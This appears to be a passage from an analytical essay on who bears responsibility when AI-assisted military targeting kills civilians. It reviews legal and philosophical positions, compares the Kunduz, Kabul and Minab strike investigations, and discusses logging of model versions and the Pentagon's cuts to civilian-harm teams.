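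Premise 3 is also a broader claim than it may appear. A commander cannot foresee which vehicle a munition will mistake for a tank, but he can foresee that it will sometimes make such mistakes. Similarly, an artillery officer knows that some shells will land off target but not which ones. If general foresight is enough to hold the artillery officer responsible, it should be enough for the commander too, provided someone has told him how often the munition fails and in what conditions.

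Sparrow argued that the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer who launched it, even if commanders accept this risk when they launch the weapon. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the weapon does. This would work well enough for resignations and dismissals, since ministers and ships' captains already lose their posts over failures they did not personally cause. But it is a poor basis for prison, because a volunteer who could not have prevented the deaths is innocent of them even if he agreed to answer for them.

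Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that commanders and developers can share responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does. He rejects the inference that if no single person is fully responsible, nobody is. If the testers knew that the detector confused water trucks with launchers, the supplier left this out of the manual and the commander never asked, then each of them bears part of the blame. Ethically, this is the most convincing reply, but criminal law makes little use of it because slight carelessness by several people does not make any one of them guilty of a war crime.

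In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes that states should pay for serious violations caused by their autonomous weapons, without anyone having to prove that a person was at fault. Domestic law often applies this rule to dangerous activities, and a 1972 treaty applies it to satellites that fall to earth. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars. Crootof wrote about autonomous weapons, but a state could apply the same rule to the water truck case.

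Such a rule would do more for families than for deterrence, unless the payments were large. At $100,000 for each of the 1,701 civilian deaths that HRANA counted in the first 40 days of the Iran war, the total would be $170 million, and Israel would owe part of that. This is about a quarter of 1 per cent of the extra $67 billion that the administration requested from Congress for operations related to the war, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). A state that had to pay for every dead civilian would have a reason to classify the dead as fighters, so the rule would need independent investigators. States would also have to accept the rule, and those that rejected a negotiating mandate in Geneva seem unlikely to.

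### Blame on the nearest operator

Military investigations risk blaming the wrong person as well as assigning too little blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator can take the blame for a complex system's failure that they had little power to prevent. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside.

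One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the signal to close a valve was sent, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Early accounts blamed the operators more than the panel.

In the water truck case, the analyst is most exposed to this. Her name is next to the approval, but the file may not name the people who set the detector's threshold or gave her under five minutes for each nomination. A promise that a human is always in the loop can make this worse, because it guarantees that there will be someone to blame but not that this person could have caught the error.

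Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often it happens. Operators are also sometimes at fault. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, although federal investigators also criticised the company's software and safety practices. A fair inquiry would examine both the operator and the company, and ask what the operator could see, how long she had and whether she was free to refuse.

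### Three investigations

In three American strikes on civilians over 11 years, accountability became weaker as time went on, although the Minab case is still open.

| | Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Kabul car, 2021 | Minab school, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 42 | 10, including 7 children | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| Cause found | Crew attacked the wrong building after equipment and procedures failed | Confirmation bias and poor communication | None published; unnamed officials cite old intelligence, haste, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI |
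| What the Pentagon published | Redacted report of more than 3,000 pages | Summary of findings; parts of an earlier inquiry after a lawsuit | No report by late November 2026 |
| Sanctions | 16 people disciplined, none tried | None | None announced |

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that belonged to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The crew was looking for a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early without a full briefing or the no-strike list, and a communications link then failed. After the aircraft moved away to avoid a suspected missile, the crew entered the target's coordinates, but the sensors pointed to an empty field, so the crew searched by eye for a building that matched a spoken description. Headquarters received the hospital's coordinates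 about a minute before the crew fired, but nobody there matched them to the no-strike list, which included the hospital.

The military found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. It concluded that this was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. That reasoning can be challenged under the Galić standard, under which recklessness can be enough for a war crime. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, so responsibility was not limited to the aircrew. Families received about $6,000 for each death. MSF asked for an independent international inquiry, but none took place.

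On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul's airport, drone operators followed an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi for about eight hours before the strike. They thought the containers he was loading into his car held explosives, but The New York Times later found that they held water for his family's home. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first called the attack a "righteous strike", and the Pentagon admitted the mistake only after the newspaper published its investigation. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war and called the strike an honest mistake. Nobody lost a job over it. The case is close to the careful version of the water truck example, except that Said's review found that a child was visible on video two minutes before the launch.

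### What is established about Minab

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March 2026 under a general from outside Central Command, and Hegseth promised that "we'll share it when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) say the report has been all but complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers told staff they intended to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest. The causes were still undisclosed on 22 November, according to a summary of an Atlantic article in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

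The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and the earliest reports gave even higher figures.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. It came closest on 19 May, when Admiral Cooper said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, as Shalev reports. In July, President Trump told Fox News he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

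In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* says the mission concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building rather than at the naval base next door. This does not show that anyone knew the building was a school, because attackers can hit the building they aimed at and still be mistaken about what it is, as happened with Basim Razzo's house. The mission also found that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence", which suggests recklessness and matters more for criminal liability. The mission cannot convict anyone, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility.

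Any role that software played is much less certain. The public evidence falls into three groups:

- It is well supported that the error, an outdated record of the site, existed before any software used it.
- Unnamed officials told the Los Angeles Times that staff fed the site into Maven with other possible targets, and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes. The officials did not know why some staff had expected Maven to flag stale information.
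- There is no public evidence that an AI model first identified the school as a target or misread an image of it. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data.

The officials' account is also hard to reconcile with CNN's report of repeated warnings about old intelligence. Both could be right if the warnings came from a different program, or if the staff who expected a warning were not the ones who saw it.

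Congress may force some disclosure. The House version of the defence bill would give the House armed services committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. But the Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, so it could delay the deadline by not declaring the report complete. According to Legal 500, the bill was also unfinished in mid-November.

### Which problems are new

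These cases are hard to resolve mostly for reasons that predate AI. The Kunduz crew and the Kabul drone operators misidentified their targets without using software like Maven. Criminal law already excused honest mistakes, armed forces investigated themselves, and governments kept the results secret. The Vincennes case shows that software suppliers, too, have been protected from lawsuits for decades.

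AI makes some of these problems worse. A faster campaign leaves more strikes to investigate. If 1 per cent of the 13,000 American targets in Iran were wrong, that would mean 130 inquiries. The inquiry into Kunduz filled more than 3,000 pages. Software also involves more people in each strike, some of them at private companies. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often work on assumptions that differ from the contract. A false assumption about who is responsible can lead to a check being missed without anyone deciding to skip it.

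Investigating a strike that relied on a neural network raises two largely new problems. The first is that an investigator can ask an analyst why she thought a truck was a launcher, and she may answer honestly, but engineers often cannot say which features of an image led a network to its score. The second is that developers retrain and replace models, so nine months after a strike, the version that nominated the truck as a target may no longer exist unless someone has saved it.

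### What logs and model records could add

Good records can solve the second of these problems and reduce the first. For the water truck, an inquiry would need:

- the images and other data that went into the detector
- the exact version of the model, its threshold and the score it gave
- what the analyst and commander saw on their screens, including any warnings
- what they opened, for how long, and what they dismissed
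- the detector's test results, and who had received them

With the saved model and data, engineers could rerun the detection, then remove the tarpaulin from the image or substitute other water trucks to see whether the score changes. These tests would not fully explain why the network produced that score, but they would show whether the detector makes the error regularly. If it does, the force can check earlier strikes for the same mistake. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so investigators would need the original output as well as the means to rerun the model.

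The records could also make the analyst seem less culpable, for example if they show that the operations staff had lowered the threshold the day before to avoid missing launchers, and that she had 60 more nominations waiting. Whoever set the threshold and the workload would then have to explain those decisions. But records can also mislead. A log might show that she viewed the image for four seconds without showing that she had already studied it on a colleague's screen. If an army logs clicks but not staffing decisions, its records will reinforce the tendency that Elish describes.

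For Minab, such records would show whether a warning appeared, who dismissed it, and whether Maven ranked the school or carried it over from an older list. Some of these records may not exist, because the military has said it may be unable to trace AI's role in a given decision. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir added a function to Maven after the strike that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This may help prevent a similar strike, but it cannot establish what staff saw in February.

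Records help only if someone outside the chain of command can read them. Much of the material would be classified, and a supplier may regard its model as a trade secret. An inspector general or a congressional committee with cleared technical staff could examine the records and the model without publishing them.

### The 2022 civilian-harm plan

After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon tried to build a system for learning from such mistakes. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin issued the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. It created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, placed specialists in the military commands and called for a central database of civilian harm. It also included measures against confirmation bias in targeting and a standard way to investigate reports and respond to families. In December 2023 the Pentagon turned much of the plan into a formal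 instruction.

The plan addressed a weakness that punishment cannot fix. Disciplining the Kunduz crew did not help the next crew recognise a hospital, but a specialist who maps the schools and clinics around a target might prevent a strike on one.

From 2025 Hegseth dismantled most of this. The Los Angeles Times reports that he cut several civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in total, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of the remaining specialists reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and commanders had also decided to leave the team out of planning. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error, since a specialist using only the official database would have seen the same wrong entry. But the job included mapping the civilian surroundings, and the school operated openly,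 so a specialist might have found it that way.

Central Command says it still takes civilian protection seriously. Cooper told Congress that the command was working to improve it, and in October the command held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and allied officers, according to The Straits Times. The centre still formally exists because Congress wrote it into law in 2022, so the Pentagon can reduce its staff but needs legislation to abolish it.
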